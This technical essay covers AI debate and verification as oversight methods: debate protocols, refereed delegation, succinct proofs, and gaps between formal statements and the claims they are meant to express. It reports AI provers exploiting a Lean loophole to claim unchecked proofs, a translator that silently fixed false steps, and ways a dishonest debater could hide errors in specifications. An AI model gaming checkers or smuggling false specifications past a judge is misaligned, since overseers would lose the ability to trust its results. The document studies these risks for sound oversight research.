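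AI systems have recently made formal proofs much easier to write. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (2026) describes how an AI system called Gauss took a Lean proof from about 20,000 lines to a complete 80,000 in five days. The result included proofs of facts as trivial as 4 = 2 + 2, and it was harder for people to tidy than for Gauss to generate. Zhang and colleagues produced about 3.2 million lines of Lean for the Poincaré conjecture and later cut them to 2.8 million. After months of preparation, the main phase took three engineers, several mathematicians and their AI agents a little over two weeks and about $25,000 in AI subscriptions and servers. They also mention a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from September 2026.

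Obfuscated arguments exploit a limit on how much the judge can read. For a proof checker, that limit is now extremely high. A person, by contrast, would need 324 days without sleep to read the Poincaré proof at ten seconds per line.

### When only the debaters can read everything

Some judges can't use this method because each check is too slow or expensive. The judge may be a person who is paid for their time, or a program that runs on a slow shared network. But if the debaters can read the whole argument, the judge needs to check only one step.

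*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* sets out rules for such a debate. Alice, Bob and the judge all know a program and its input. Alice claims that the program outputs 1, and Bob disputes it. Alice writes out a transcript with one entry for each step of the program. Bob names an entry he considers wrong and the earlier entries it depends on. The judge reads only those entries and redoes the step. Alice wins if her entry is correct, and otherwise Bob wins.

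The calculation for 8,633 shows why Bob can always catch a false transcript. Suppose Alice wants the number to pass the test, so her transcript has to end in 1 instead of 7,020. She can do the whole calculation correctly and write 1 at the end, or she can change an earlier entry and continue correctly from there. But at least one step must be wrong, because the calculation starts from 2 and correct steps from there lead to 7,020. Bob finds the wrong step by doing the calculation himself and naming the first entry in her transcript that differs from his.

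If the program runs for T steps, the honest debater needs time at most proportional to T log T, which is little more than the calculation itself takes. However large T is, the judge makes a fixed number of queries to the source of answers, which must be used sparingly. The guarantee also holds against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power, because any transcript that ends in a false result must contain an error.

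Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted the bits the judge has to read when the program is a circuit, a network of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads that gate's number and three bits from Alice's transcript, one for the gate's output and two for its inputs. In a circuit of a billion gates, the gate's number takes 30 bits, so the judge reads 33 bits in total.

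Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that, for every problem efficient debate can decide, the judge only has to read a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the question's length. This broader result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't show that a realistic honest debater could produce the arguments it needs. For the circuit, by contrast, the honest debater only has to evaluate the gates.

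Some steps in a program can be questions for people. One example in the 2024 paper is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions exclude any study with clear methodological flaws, and deciding which studies have them takes judgement. The debaters predict what a person would decide about each study, and a person looks only at a decision that the debaters dispute. In its simplest form, the method assumes people always give the same answer to the same question. When answers vary, the debaters have to argue about probabilities, and the judge has to take samples.

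The program can also be a proof checker. Alice then supplies a proof as her witness, and the transcript records the checker's run on it. For a proof like the one about Pythagorean triples, Bob would do the 16,000 hours of checking and the judge would test a single line. If Alice argued that a 2,048-bit number is prime because no block contains a factor, Bob could point to the first block for which she gave no proof, even if he didn't know where the factors are.

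### Finding the first disagreement by halving

In these debates Alice has to hand over a transcript as long as the computation. Refereed delegation, a related method from computer science, avoids this. Two parties run the same program on the same input and report different results to a referee who lacks the computing power to run it. The referee asks both for the state of the computation at the halfway point. If their answers match, the first disagreement is in the second half; otherwise it is in the first half. The referee then repeats the process on the half that contains the disagreement. Each round halves the disputed stretch, so a billion steps take about 30 rounds. At the end, the parties agree on the state before a single step but disagree on the state after it, and the referee runs that step to see who is wrong.

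The 2024 debate paper contains a close variant in which only Alice gives the middle state and Bob chooses which half to dispute. The judge reads entire states, so the variant works best for programs that use little memory.

For larger programs, the parties send a short hash of each state instead of the full state. Nobody can feasibly find two different states with the same hash. When the search reaches a single step, one party reveals only the parts of memory that this step reads or writes, with evidence that they match the agreed hash. In the protocol of *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022), the referee's work grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps and of the size of the memory. The parties do much more work because they must run the program and hash its memory repeatedly.

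Blockchain developers have used this method. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers maintain by repeating the same calculations, so running a large program elsewhere and posting only the result takes much less computation. If someone challenges the result, a small program on the blockchain can settle the dispute.

*BitVMX* (2024) describes such a system for Bitcoin. The two sides search for the first conflicting step only if they disagree about the final hash. They can divide the disputed stretch into more than two parts to save rounds. With 32 parts, the prover publishes 31 new hashes per round, so searching 32⁶ steps (slightly more than a billion) takes 186 hashes over 6 rounds, compared with 30 hashes over 30 rounds for simple halving. On a slow network, fewer rounds may be worth the extra data. When the search ends, the prover reveals everything about the conflicting step,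 and the other side can challenge it.

*Proofs of Proof-of-Stake with Sublinear Complexity* (2022) uses the same search to decide which of two claimed blockchain histories is genuine. The parties disagree about which committees were in charge over time, and the search finds the first committee on which they differ. The verifier then checks whether more than half of the previous committee signed for it, instead of checking a step of a calculation.

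In *Refereed Learning* (2025), two provers answer questions for a verifier that can also query a reliable but resource-intensive source. The verifier uses the provers' answers as long as they match. At the first mismatch, it queries the source once to find out which prover lied, and relies on the other prover from then on. If one of the two is always honest, the verifier never needs a second query.

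Refereed delegation resembles the prime-counting debate from 2018, which also halved a dispute until one small item was left. But in that debate, Bob might have no feasible way to tell which half of the numbers contained the mistake. In refereed delegation, the honest party has run the program and holds every intermediate state or can recompute it, so it answers correctly in all 30 rounds. A party that had to guess which half contained the error each time would reach the faulty step about once in a billion attempts. Obfuscation doesn't arise because the honest party can assess every step.

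The guarantee requires that both parties accept the same program and that at least one of them is honest and actually runs it, because the search never starts if both report the same false result.

### The true claims that fail

A judge that accepts only arguments written out in full is sound, because no false claim has a full and correct argument. But it is incomplete, because an honest debater with a true claim loses if it lacks the resources to write the whole argument out.

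A full argument that Black can force a win from a certain Go position must include a reply to every sequence of moves White might try. If White has 100 options in each of 20 turns, there are 10⁴⁰ sequences. Two debaters with unlimited computing power could settle the claim by playing a single game, because each would always know the best move. Real debaters can't write out the full argument or be sure of playing perfectly. Unless someone finds a shorter proof, the judge has to reject the claim even if it is true.

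Barnes and Christiano concluded from cases like this that if the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only what someone could verify with that debater's resources. Debaters who work in polynomial time can thus establish only claims in the complexity class MA, named for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin writes a message of manageable length, and Arthur, who has limited time but may use random numbers, checks it. If the claim is true, some message has more than a two-thirds chance of convincing Arthur, and if it is false, every message has less than a one-third chance. Arthur can make his mistakes as rare as he likes by repeating the check. MA is much like NP, except that the check may involve chance.

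This is a large step down from the original theorem, which covered PSPACE, and from cross-examination, which extended it to NEXP, a class whose claims can have exponentially long proofs. Both results required debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano had never expected to have such debaters, but they had hoped that a trained system's internal concepts would let it navigate an enormous argument and unpack only the parts the judge asked about. Obfuscated arguments convinced them that this was too optimistic.

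A reader of their post suggested that both debaters write detailed arguments at the start and then quote from each other's text. The reply was that this works and is close to how debate would probably run in practice, but it covers only arguments short enough to write down.

They also thought that this limit matters in practice. A human expert can be justifiably 90% confident of many more things than they could prove to a layperson step by step in a reasonable time. Formal proofs widen the gap because they have to spell out steps an expert would skip. Perelman supplied the key arguments for the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, but the Lean proofs came only in 2026. A judge that accepted only formal proofs would have had to reject the theorem for more than twenty years after mathematicians knew it was true.

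Making formalisation easier raises the limit but doesn't remove it. Heule and colleagues conjecture that their result for two groups holds for any number of groups. This would mean that once enough whole numbers are divided up, at least one group must contain a Pythagorean triple. They consider it possible that the conjecture is true but each case can be proved only by brute force, with proofs that grow so fast that the usual axioms of mathematics can't prove the general statement.

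The 2024 debate paper leaves open the more practical question of whether some form of debate could let the honest side win efficiently when no checkable transcript of manageable length exists, without making obfuscated arguments a problem again.

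## Encodings that let a machine find one false step with few checks

When an argument can be written out in full, the methods so far require the judge either to check every line or to rely on an honest opponent who checks every line and points to the mistake. Cryptographers have found a third option that needs no opponent. The party claiming the result, usually called the prover, encodes the transcript so that a single false step shows up almost everywhere in the encoding, and the judge checks one random place.

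### Spreading one error over a polynomial

The calculation for 8,633 repeatedly squares a number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 8,633. Starting from 2, it gives 4, 16, 256, 5,105. Suppose a dishonest prover writes 2, 4, 16, 254, 4,085 instead. The third step is wrong, because 16² is 256, but the fourth follows correctly from the wrong number. The error at each step is the number the prover wrote minus the correct result of applying that step to the prover's previous number, so the errors are 0, 0, −2, 0. A judge that checks one random step finds the mistake one time in four.

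Now take the polynomial whose value at 1 is the first error, at 2 the second, and so on:

E(X) = (X − 1)(X − 2)(X − 4).

The polynomial equals −2 at X = 3 and zero at X = 1, 2 and 4. It is nonzero everywhere else; for example, it is 12 at X = 5 and 40 at X = 6. If all four steps were right, it would be zero everywhere. So a judge that checked its value at one random point would almost always detect the mistake.

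The judge needs a finite set of numbers from which to pick a random point, so these methods use a finite field, a finite set whose members we can add, subtract, multiply and divide. The remainders after division by a prime are one example. With the prime 10,007, the judge would miss the mistake at only 3 of the 10,007 points.

The advantage grows with the length of the transcript. If one step in 2³⁰ (about a billion) is false, a judge who checks 1,000 random steps has about a one in a million chance of finding it. To do better, the judge needs the value of a function such as E at a random point. That value depends on every step, so the judge can't compute it without reading the whole transcript, and the prover has to supply it in a form that lets the judge detect a lie.

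Here is one way to do that when every step squares the previous entry and the arithmetic takes place in the field. The prover finds the polynomial W whose values at 1, 2, 3 and so on are the entries of the transcript. Step i is correct exactly when W(i + 1) − W(i)² = 0. Let T be the number of steps, and let Z(X) = (X − 1)(X − 2)…(X − T), which is zero at the step numbers and nowhere else. If every step is correct, then W(X + 1) − W(X)² is zero wherever Z is, so Z divides it exactly. The prover can then supply a quotient Q for which

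W(X + 1) − W(X)² = Q(X) · Z(X).

If one step is false, say step 700, no Q can make this identity hold. At X = 700 the right side is zero and the left side isn't, so the two sides are different polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree in at most d points, because their difference has at most d zeros. W passes through T + 1 entries, so its degree is at most T, and squaring it gives a degree of at most 2T. With T = 2³⁰, the two sides therefore agree in at most 2³¹ points.

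The judge picks a random r from a field of about 2⁶⁴ elements, asks the prover for W(r), W(r + 1) and Q(r), and tests the identity. A false transcript passes with probability at most

2³¹ / 2⁶⁴ = 2⁻³³,

which is about one in 8.6 billion. Neither side has to know which step is false. Similar tests confirm that the transcript begins and ends with the right entries, and practical systems number the steps in a way that lets the judge compute Z(r) with about 30 squarings.

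The bound holds only if the prover fixes W and Q before learning r. Otherwise the prover could invent three numbers that satisfy the equation. It therefore first sends a commitment, a short piece of data that ties it to particular polynomials of limited degree, so it can't feasibly give a false value later.

### Why the judge's rules have to be public

In the test, the judge applies its rule ("square the previous entry") to W(r), a weighted mixture of all the transcript's entries at a point r that belongs to no step. The judge can still square W(r) because the rule is a formula.

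A proof checker's rules can also be written as formulas. Any program with limited running time can be expressed as logic gates acting on zeros and ones, and each gate has an arithmetic version: "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas give the usual answers for zeros and ones, but they also work on other numbers. For x = 5 and y = 7, "and" gives 35 and "or" gives −23. These results have no logical meaning, but the identity requires only that they follow the formula.

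These encodings don't work when the judgments come from a black box, because they require judgments on weighted mixtures of cases. A person can decide whether a study of caffeine and learning has a serious flaw, but not whether three times one study minus twice another does. Similarly, a database can return results for its records but not for a mixture of them. Without the rules behind the results, the prover and judge can only query the black box on real cases, which limits them to spot checks.

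### Mixing the two halves of a dispute

The halving search from refereed delegation needs a party who knows which half contains the error. The sum-check protocol, which underlies many of these methods, also covers a billion items in 30 rounds, but without anyone having to choose a half.

Suppose a prover claims that 3, 1, 4 and 2 add up to 11, when the real total is 10. The judge asks for the totals of the two halves. The true totals are 4 and 6, so the prover has to lie about at least one, and it answers 4 and 7. The judge now picks a random number r, here 5, and computes (1 − r) × first half + r × second half. The prover's totals give −4 × 4 + 5 × 7 = 19.

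Combining the original numbers in the same way, 3 with 4 and 1 with 2, would give 8 and 6. These add up to 14, so the prover now has to defend a false claim about two numbers instead of four. It answers 8 and 11. The judge picks 3 as the next random number and gets −2 × 8 + 3 × 11 = 17. It then computes the true value for the first time, −2 × 8 + 3 × 6 = 2, and rejects the claim.

Mixing the two totals almost always preserves the prover's error, whichever total contains it. If the totals are off by a and b, the mixture is off by (1 − r)a + rb. Since a + b isn't zero, at most one value of r makes this zero. Over 30 rounds in a field of 2⁶⁴ elements, the prover escapes detection with probability at most 30/2⁶⁴, or about one in 600 quadrillion.

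At the end, the judge needs one true value to compare with. If a formula generates the billion numbers, the judge can compute this value quickly by evaluating the formula once, at the random point. More complicated formulas require the prover to send a few extra numbers per round.

Claims about logic fit this pattern. An arithmetic formula can encode a set of yes-or-no conditions on 100 variables by equaling 1 when an assignment satisfies every condition and 0 otherwise. Summing it over all 2¹⁰⁰ assignments counts the solutions, so "no assignment works" becomes the claim that the sum is zero. With a large enough field, the judge can test that claim in 100 rounds without seeing a refutation.

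The theorem IP = PSPACE extends this to every problem in PSPACE, the class that the 2018 debate theorem covers with two opposing debaters. IP stands for interactive proofs, in which one untrusted prover answers questions from a judge that runs in polynomial time and uses random numbers. When the judge is a program with public code, a single prover is enough in theory, although it may need as much computing power as the debaters in that theorem.

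By the PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem, anyone with an ordinary proof can rewrite it in a longer form, with only polynomial growth, so that a checker can test it by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. If the claim is false, the checker rejects at least half the time, whatever the prover has written, and repeating the test makes mistakes as rare as we like.

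### Succinct proofs and what they cost

For a long time these results were purely theoretical, because the encoded proofs were far too long to produce. In the 1990s, work by Joe Kilian and Silvio Micali started a line of much shorter proofs, which Chen, Kalai and Xi describe in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) as already in wide use. These proofs are usually called SNARKs (succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge). Rothblum, writing for the company Succinct, compares a SNARK to a small receipt that anyone can check in a fraction of the time the computation took.

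The prover commits to its data and then hashes the commitment to obtain the random point, so the judge doesn't have to take part. This weakens the guarantee somewhat because, unlike sum-check, a SNARK is sound only against provers that lack the computing power to keep trying commitments until they get a point at which a false claim passes. According to *Sum-check Is All You Need* (Thaler, 2025), the fastest SNARKs get their speed from sophisticated uses of the sum-check protocol.

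Most people who want such a proof now use a zkVM, or zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs an ordinary program and proves that it ran correctly. "Zero-knowledge" means the proof can keep the prover's data secret, which an AI debate doesn't need. *Unaligned Incentives* (2025) describes the central object as a table with one row for each clock cycle of a processor. The prover shows that each row leads to the next under the processor's rules. Ethereum, a large public blockchain, plans to use these proofs for whole blocks of transactions. The computers that maintain it would then check one proof per block instead of repeating every transaction (Neuder, 2026, *A native zkEVM scales bandwidth, not just execution*).

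Researchers have also applied SNARKs to formal proofs. The Stanford project zkPi built a circuit by hand for part of Lean's logic. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *microLean and macroLean*, a student project at MIT, instead ran an existing checker for all of Lean inside a zkVM. The resulting proof certifies that the checker accepted a proof of the stated theorem. They tried it on three very easy theorems:

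| Theorem | Checking directly in Lean | Producing the succinct proof | Checking the succinct proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triple negation implies single negation | 1.2 ms | 12 s | 58 ms |
| n + 0 = 0 + n | 2.3 ms | 105 s | 151 ms |
| n + m = m + n | 2.6 ms | 120 s | 135 ms |

Producing the proofs took between 10,000 and 46,000 times as long as checking the theorems directly. Checking the succinct proof also took the judge about 50 times as long as running Lean. A compressed version took 15 to 19 minutes to produce, but it was about 4 kilobytes long and took under 0.3 seconds to check for all three theorems. The compression step doesn't grow with the theorem, so a judge would save a lot of time on a proof that takes Lean hours to check, though the prover would need a very long time to produce it.

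Other measurements also show that proving a computation takes far more work than running it. Gassmann, Chaliasos and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance*, ran 58 programs on two leading zkVMs and found that work taking milliseconds on an ordinary processor took seconds to hours to prove, even with a fast graphics card. *Prezta* (2026) uses a zkVM to prove that a request satisfies an access policy, and each proof takes about 14 or 28 seconds. Rothblum puts the overhead of the best systems at between ten thousand and a million times the original computation.

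In a16z crypto's *The path to secure and efficient zkVMs*, Justin Thaler writes that proving a computation takes close to a million times as much work as running it, and suggests that mainstream use probably requires a factor of 10,000 or less. He also explains that proving all of Ethereum's activity for under a million dollars a year is less impressive than the industry makes it sound, because the underlying computation costs about $25 a year. Speed has improved. Succinct announced in November 2025 that it could prove Ethereum blocks as fast as they appear with 16 graphics processors, but this is a company's claim about its own product, on a workload that developers have optimised heavily.

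At an overhead of 10,000, a succinct proof would increase the 16,000 processor hours it took to check the proof about Pythagorean triples to 160 million. Refereed delegation would take thousands of times less computation, because the honest party does little more than repeat the original check. But it requires an honest party, whereas a succinct proof protects the judge even if nobody else looks at the transcript. That protection could justify the extra computation when the only available opponent is another copy of the system under suspicion.

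Bugs are a more immediate danger than the one-in-billions chance that a randomly chosen point fails to expose a false claim. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026) warns that one wrong multiplication routine in a zkVM can silently invalidate every proof it produces. The program being proved can have bugs too. Wang and colleagues describe how Google used a succinct proof to show, without revealing the algorithm, that it had a faster quantum algorithm for breaking a type of encryption. The security firm Trail of Bits found bugs in Google's code and used them to produce a valid proof that it had an even better algorithm, although it didn't. Programmers are now using proof checkers to rule out such mistakes. For example, Lean's *ArkLib* is a library of machine-checked proofs about sum-check and related protocols.

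### Arguments that nobody can write out

Succinct proofs reduce the judge's work, but the prover still needs the complete transcript or witness. A zkVM first records the full history of the program's run. *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (2026) explains that the prover can produce a proof only if this record satisfies every constraint.

In the factoring dispute, the dishonest debater can't write out the divisions for a 2,048-bit number, so it has no argument to encode. An honest debater has the same problem when its true claim rests on an equally long argument. The encoding therefore restores soundness with few checks by the judge, but it doesn't improve completeness.

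The limit that Barnes and Christiano described for debaters with limited computing power also applies to a single prover in an interactive proof. In principle, the prover could convince a program that Black can force a win in the Go position with 10⁴⁰ possible sequences of White's moves, but unless it found a shortcut, it would have to work through all of those sequences to answer the program's questions.

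### Judges that can only be queried

A theorem about proofs or computation *relativises* if it stays true when everyone involved can query the same oracle, whatever the oracle's answers are. IP = PSPACE does not relativise. If the prover and the judge can query an oracle with random answers, a single prover can no longer establish every claim in PSPACE. The protocol needs the oracle's answers at points with coordinates other than 0 and 1, where the oracle is undefined. Even if we extended the oracle to those points with more random answers, its answers wouldn't fit a low-degree polynomial.

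The 2018 debate theorem relativises. If the judge's algorithm uses an oracle, it queries the oracle only on real cases, so the proof holds unchanged. When the judge is a black box, a second debater therefore takes the place of the polynomials.

Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall of the UK AI Security Institute turned this into a rule of thumb. As Chen and colleagues quote it, a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The reasoning is that we can ask a person questions, but we can't read their judgement as a circuit or extend it to other numbers. The rule makes sense for human judges, but it doesn't apply to proof checkers, whose code everyone can read. Relativising also doesn't protect a debate against obfuscated arguments, which depend on the limits of the debaters' knowledge.

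Chen and colleagues still want to avoid using a second debater, because debate assumes that the two systems are equally capable and that one of them is truthful. No single-prover method can work for every computation that uses an oracle, but they construct methods for special cases, such as computations that tolerate a few wrong answers.

### How few bits the judge has to read

If a debate does have two sides, the judge needs to read very little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a method that needs 33 bits for a circuit of a billion gates, and they prove that the judge can't do much better. Suppose the answer depends on every one of the n bits in the question. A judge that reads q bits, choosing each based on the previous ones, can read from fewer than 2^q different places across all possible debates. If that number is less than n, the judge never reads some bit that could change the answer.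 So q must be at least about log₂ n, which is 20 for a question of a million bits. Letting the judge use random numbers saves at most a few bits.

The paper gives about 20 bits as the amount the judge must read in practice for a million-bit question, however hard it is, which is a little low. Twenty is the minimum, and the method for circuits needs more if the circuit is much larger than the question. With a circuit of a trillion gates, the judge would read 43 bits. That is still very few, and it would be hard to prove that any particular problem needs many more than the minimum. A proof that some problem in NP requires log₂ n + 6 bits for an n-bit question would also show that the problem needs circuits of at least 8n gates, and the best bound of that kind so far is about 5n.

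These counts measure how much the judge has to read once the opponent has pointed to the right place. Finding that place is the hard part of an obfuscated argument, and the general theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the number of bits stays logarithmic for debaters with less.

They also ask what happens when the verifier is a large language model or another opaque system. The method for circuits relies on everyone knowing how the gates connect. A language model is a program, so two debaters who have its weights could settle a dispute about what it outputs. If one run takes 10¹⁵ gate operations, the judge would have to read about 53 bits, and this would establish only that the model gave a certain answer. To exploit the model's structure, as the provers above exploit a formula, a debater would have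 to understand why the model accepts one argument and rejects another, which is hard to work out from the weights. If the company that runs the model keeps the weights secret, the debaters can only query the model as a black-box oracle.

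## What a checked proof leaves unchecked

When a proof checker accepts a proof, the steps are almost certainly right. But a dishonest debater can still win by proving something other than the claim in dispute. A judge who relies on the checker trusts that the formal statement matches the intended claim, that its definitions and axioms are right, and that the checker has no bugs. If the claim is about a real system, the judge also trusts that the formal model fits it.

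### Two true theorems about unsafe systems

Suppose a bank wants proof that its software never overdraws an account. A programmer states in Lean that for all natural numbers *balance* and *payment*,

0 ≤ balance − payment.

Lean accepts a one-line proof that an account balance, written as a natural number, is never negative after a withdrawal. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and the theorem holds even if the software pays out 5 from an account that contains 3. If the same theorem is stated for integers, 3 − 5 is −2 and no proof exists. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) lists similar conventions in Lean, such as 2/0 = 0.

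For example, suppose a crossing has two traffic lights, both red at the start. A fault in the controller switches both lights whenever its timer reaches 60 seconds, so after a minute both turn green. An engineer models the timer as a number that runs from 0 to 59 and then returns to 0. In this model the timer never reaches 60 and no light ever changes, so the engineer can give a proof, correct at every step, that the two lights are never green together.

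An opponent can expose both mistakes with a test lemma, a small extra theorem whose truth people can judge for themselves. The checker will also accept a proof from the engineer's definitions that neither light ever turns green, and a proof from the bank's definitions that a payment of 5 from a balance of 3 obeys the rule.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a mistake like the engineer's in CombiBench, a set of formal problems for testing AI provers. An earlier version of one problem assumed that no number smaller than N was a period of a sequence. Zero is smaller than N and trivially counts as a period, so the assumptions contradicted each other and any conclusion followed from them.

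### How often translations go wrong

A mistranslation can make the formal statement stronger or weaker than the intended claim. If it's stronger, an honest debater may be unable to prove it, which hurts completeness. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum as an example. If the formal version omits the requirement that the set be nonempty, Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, but it is false, so no proof of it will pass. A weaker statement is more dangerous because a dishonest debater may be able to prove it even though the intended claim is false.

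Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often a translation compiles, so that Lean can read it, but has the wrong meaning. Eight systems translated 227 statements from university textbooks. Two language models graded the results, and people checked samples of the grades. The gap between compiling and being accepted by the graders was largest for an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could test its drafts in Lean. Its translations compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but the graders accepted translations for only 57.7%. Human reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but were rejected, and confirmed that 54 were wrong, nearly a quarter of the 227 statements. Feedback from Lean accounted for most of the agent's improvement in compiling, but nearly half of that improvement consisted of translations that failed the test of meaning.

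Newer models do much better on the same textbook statements. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 compiling translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Two other models reviewed these rejections and attributed only four to real translation errors. The review wasn't fully independent, because Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers.

For debate, it matters more how faithfully a system translates false claims. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a tool that translates students' proof steps into Lean. Experts judged that it had mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones, a rate about ten times higher. Often a small error in the student's step stopped the Lean version from compiling, and the system corrected the error despite instructions to keep the student's meaning. A translator that did this in a debate would repair the dishonest debater's false step before it reached the checker.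 Accuracy figures based on true statements may therefore make these translators look safer than they are.

People make these mistakes too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five widely used sets of formal problems, about 10,000 problems in total. The checks raised 4,833 warnings. Many were duplicates or false alarms, but 398 came with a machine-checked certificate that something was wrong, such as a counterexample or a contradiction among the assumptions.

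### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, which had worked on about 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results have Lean formalizations, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. OpenAI warned that some unformalized results could have problems. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but worries about the proofs that nobody has checked in Lean.

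A Lean formalization doesn't settle everything. One entry in OpenAI's catalogue states a weakened form of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Kang and Kim (2026) point out in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* that the catalogue lists the entry's review status as unchecked.

A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. It published a paper and Lean code. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that, as of 20 September, a search had found no announcement of an outside audit confirming that the Lean statements match the official prize problem.

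On the day of the October release, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen published *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), which compares the code with the paper. The Lean lemmas often assume stronger bounds on the derivatives of functions than the paper does, so they prove less. The three conclude that the code does not guarantee that the written proof is correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a real solution, different from the one in the paper, and that OpenAI considers this possible.

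A judge who only wants to know whether the equations can break down could accept the Lean proof after checking its final statement, even if the paper differs from it. But a mismatch between a lemma in the paper and its Lean version matters to a judge who relies on the written argument. The two sides in a debate would therefore have to agree beforehand whether the paper or the Lean proof counts as the argument.

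### Bugs in the checker

A soundness bug is a mistake in a proof checker that lets someone prove a contradiction, and therefore any statement. Such bugs are rare. Nobody reported one in the kernel of Lean 3, but *Lean4Lean* (2024) recounts that some got in when developers extended the kernel for Lean 4, partly to make it faster. For Coq, another widely used proof assistant, *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) cites an average of one critical bug a year.

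A debater who exploits such a bug takes a risk, because the opponent can use the same bug to prove the opposite. Two accepted proofs of contradictory claims show the judge that the checker is broken. The judge can also run the proof through an independently written checker. *Lean4Lean* presents one for Lean and argues that Lean needs more than one.

Loopholes around the kernel are easier to exploit. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a command called "apply?" could report success even though the kernel hadn't checked a finished theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs claimed for the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. They expect systems trained by trial and error to find any loophole that increases their reward, and debaters would be trained the same way. A solver can also prove any statement that its file already includes as an axiom. Lean can list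 the axioms behind a theorem, so people can catch this by checking the list.

### Tests that measure the wrong thing

Test suites are a weaker kind of machine verifier, and their specification is a collection of examples. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks taken from real projects, and a solution counts as correct if it passes tests hidden from the AI system. Three software experts reviewed each task before the set came out in 2024.

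*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in about 82 of the tasks (59.4%), or 16% of the full set. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. For example, one task's tests required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct program that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that weren't in the description. One description mentioned a single bug, but the tests checked fixes for three.

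OpenAI recommended a different set, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that set too, as it explains in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. A review with AI agents confirmed 200 of these as broken, and a separate review by software engineers confirmed 249.

Strict tests mostly hurt completeness by rejecting good work, while tests that cover too little hurt soundness by letting incomplete solutions pass. An audit that starts from failed tasks will mostly find strict tests, so the share of lenient tests in SWE-bench Verified could be higher than the audit suggests. In SWE-bench Pro, engineers named low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, while the agent review found it in only 4.1%. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks in this set, although OpenAI estimates that only about 70% are sound.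 By that estimate, at least a tenth of the tasks are broken but were passed anyway, whether through lenient tests, lucky guesses or memory of the original code.

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians, had even more errors. The research organisation Epoch AI reports in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that its June 2026 update dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

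The errors remained for a long time, even though these specifications were far shorter than any sizable proof and experts had read them. Reviewers found the errors once they looked harder. An AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems a month before the update, and OpenAI says such flaws have become easier to detect because models can now inspect tasks in much greater depth. Most of these errors could have been found but were overlooked, and an opponent with a strong incentive to find them might have done so sooner.

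### Whether a wrong specification can be an obfuscated argument

Barnes and Christiano's conditions for obfuscation require, among other things, that both debaters know the conclusion is wrong and that the argument is too large to search, so an overlooked error alone doesn't meet them.

Theorems in mathematics usually fail the size condition, because the statement is tiny compared with the proof. In August 2026, OpenAI released 249 pages containing ten results, each with a Lean proof, and a reader who trusts Lean can skip the proofs. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites Kallel and El Louadi for the same point about another release, in which the statements people had to audit were a small fraction of the checked proof.

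If the debaters know a counterexample to the intended claim, they can also trace the mistake. In the bank's case, the counterexample is a balance of 3 and a payment of 5. The intended claim is false for these numbers but the formal one is true, so some part of the formula must have a different value from the one people intended. The debaters compare the intended and formal values part by part. The values match for the balance and the payment, but the difference should be −2 and Lean gives 0. Like the honest party in refereed delegation, the honest debater never has to guess, because it knows both values for every part.

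A debater could try to hide a hard problem in the specification. For example, the safety rules for a machine might exempt any command whose hash equals a particular string. Nobody could feasibly find such a command, or show that there isn't one. But the opponent could point to the exemption and ask why it's there, and the judge could find it suspicious without seeing a counterexample.

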